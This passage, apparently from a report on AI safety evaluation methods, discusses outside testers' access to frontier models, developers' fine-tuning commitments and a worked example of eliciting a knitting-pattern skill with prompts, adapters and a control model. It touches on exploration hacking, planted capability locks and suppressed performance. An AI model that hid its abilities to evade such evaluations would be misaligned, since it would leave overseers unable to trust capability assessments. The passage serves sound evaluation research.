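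Outside testers have less access. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research mainly from what it knew of earlier models and from information Anthropic provided, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning.

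METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and reports that it is a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR also thinks full automation of AI research is unlikely, but it is not certain of this. It is right to be less confident about the second claim, since it could observe high scores directly but had to infer the limit of the model's abilities.

OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without biological safeguards. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after first getting access and a final report two weeks later. A schedule like this leaves little time to collect demonstrations and train adapters on them.

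Some developers and researchers train models on the dangerous task itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment to fine-tune models on the capability being evaluated, with resources that reflect what the relevant attackers would have. The review scores this commitment 75% for how well it justifies the elicitation effort, and notes that the developer could have specified how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning. *Exploration Hacking* simulates the set-up that Wallace and colleagues used in 2025 to elicit biosecurity skills, and cites malicious fine-tuning of openly released models as a reason prompting may not be enough.

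Specifying the training effort matters most when elicitation fails. A successful adapter shows that the model can be made to perform the task, but readers can't judge a failure without knowing how many examples the evaluators used, who wrote them, how large the adapter was and how many settings they tried.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can follow knitting patterns. In each problem, the model reads a short written pattern and must work out how many stitches are on the needle after the last row. The patterns use abbreviations such as "k2tog", which removes one stitch, and "yo", which adds one. Before starting, the evaluator sets a threshold of 70% correct with one attempt per problem. The evaluator has 400 test problems and separate sets for training and for choosing settings.

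The evaluator also has a control model of the same size and design, whose developer left all text about knitting out of its training data.

The plain prompt gives a score of 18%. The evaluator reads the failures and finds 40 correct answers, written in words, that the scoring program missed. Fixing the program raises the score to 28%. The table shows this score and the later ones, all invented and all calculated with the corrected program. With 400 problems, chance could move each score by up to about 5 points in either direction.

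| Method | Model under test | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 28% | 1% |
| Prompt with five worked examples | 46% | 4% |
| Adapter with 100 parameters, 200 training problems | 76% | 6% |
| Rank-8 LoRA, 1,000 training problems | 84% | 62% |

After testing the model with the plain prompt, the evaluator can report that it solves about 28% of these problems with that prompt and one attempt, but it would be wrong to report that the model can't reach 70%.

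After testing the prompt with examples, the evaluator can report that anyone able to prompt the model can reach about 46%. The same examples hardly helped the control, so they don't supply the skill by themselves. An evaluator who stopped here might report that the model is below the threshold. That would be accurate for these two prompts, but someone could bring the model over the threshold with a little training.

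The small adapter raises the model's score past the threshold, so the evaluator can report that someone with access to the weights and 200 solved problems can get the model to about 76%. That is enough to make a decision about risk, wherever the ability came from.

The same training took the control, a model that knows nothing about knitting, only to 6%, so 100 parameters and 200 problems are not enough to teach the skill from scratch. The evaluator can therefore write that the tested model's original weights supplied most of what it needed. The control doesn't rule out that the adapter mainly taught the answer format, because a model that can't count the stitches gains nothing from a better format. The evidence against that comes from having read the failed answers and fixed the scoring program.

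We still can't conclude that the model already had the whole skill. It may have known the abbreviations and how to add and subtract, but never combined the two. Sampling the untrained model repeatedly would help test this, as would comparing the EDL for real patterns with the EDL for patterns whose abbreviations have shuffled meanings.

With the larger adapter, the evaluator can report that training on 1,000 solved problems raises the model's score to about 84%. But the same training raised the control's score from almost nothing to 62%, so it can teach much of the skill, and the model's last 8 points could come from elicitation or teaching. The evaluator can't subtract 62 from 84 and call the remaining 22 points elicited, because the same training may do different things in the two models. The control's score also shows that leaving knitting out of a model's training data would give little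 protection against someone with 1,000 solved problems.

If the model under test had never scored above 33%, even with the larger adapter, the evaluator could report that it scored at most 33% with up to 1,000 solved problems, adapters of up to 10 million parameters and, say, six learning rates. Running the same training on a copy with a planted lock would show whether the method can remove at least that kind of suppression.

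The control's score would then matter even more. If it still reached 62%, the evaluator should suspect that something was holding the tested model back, because a model that has read about knitting should not learn it more slowly than one that hasn't. If the control also stayed near 33%, the training was probably too weak to teach the skill, and the evaluator could report only that neither model reached the threshold with this amount of training.
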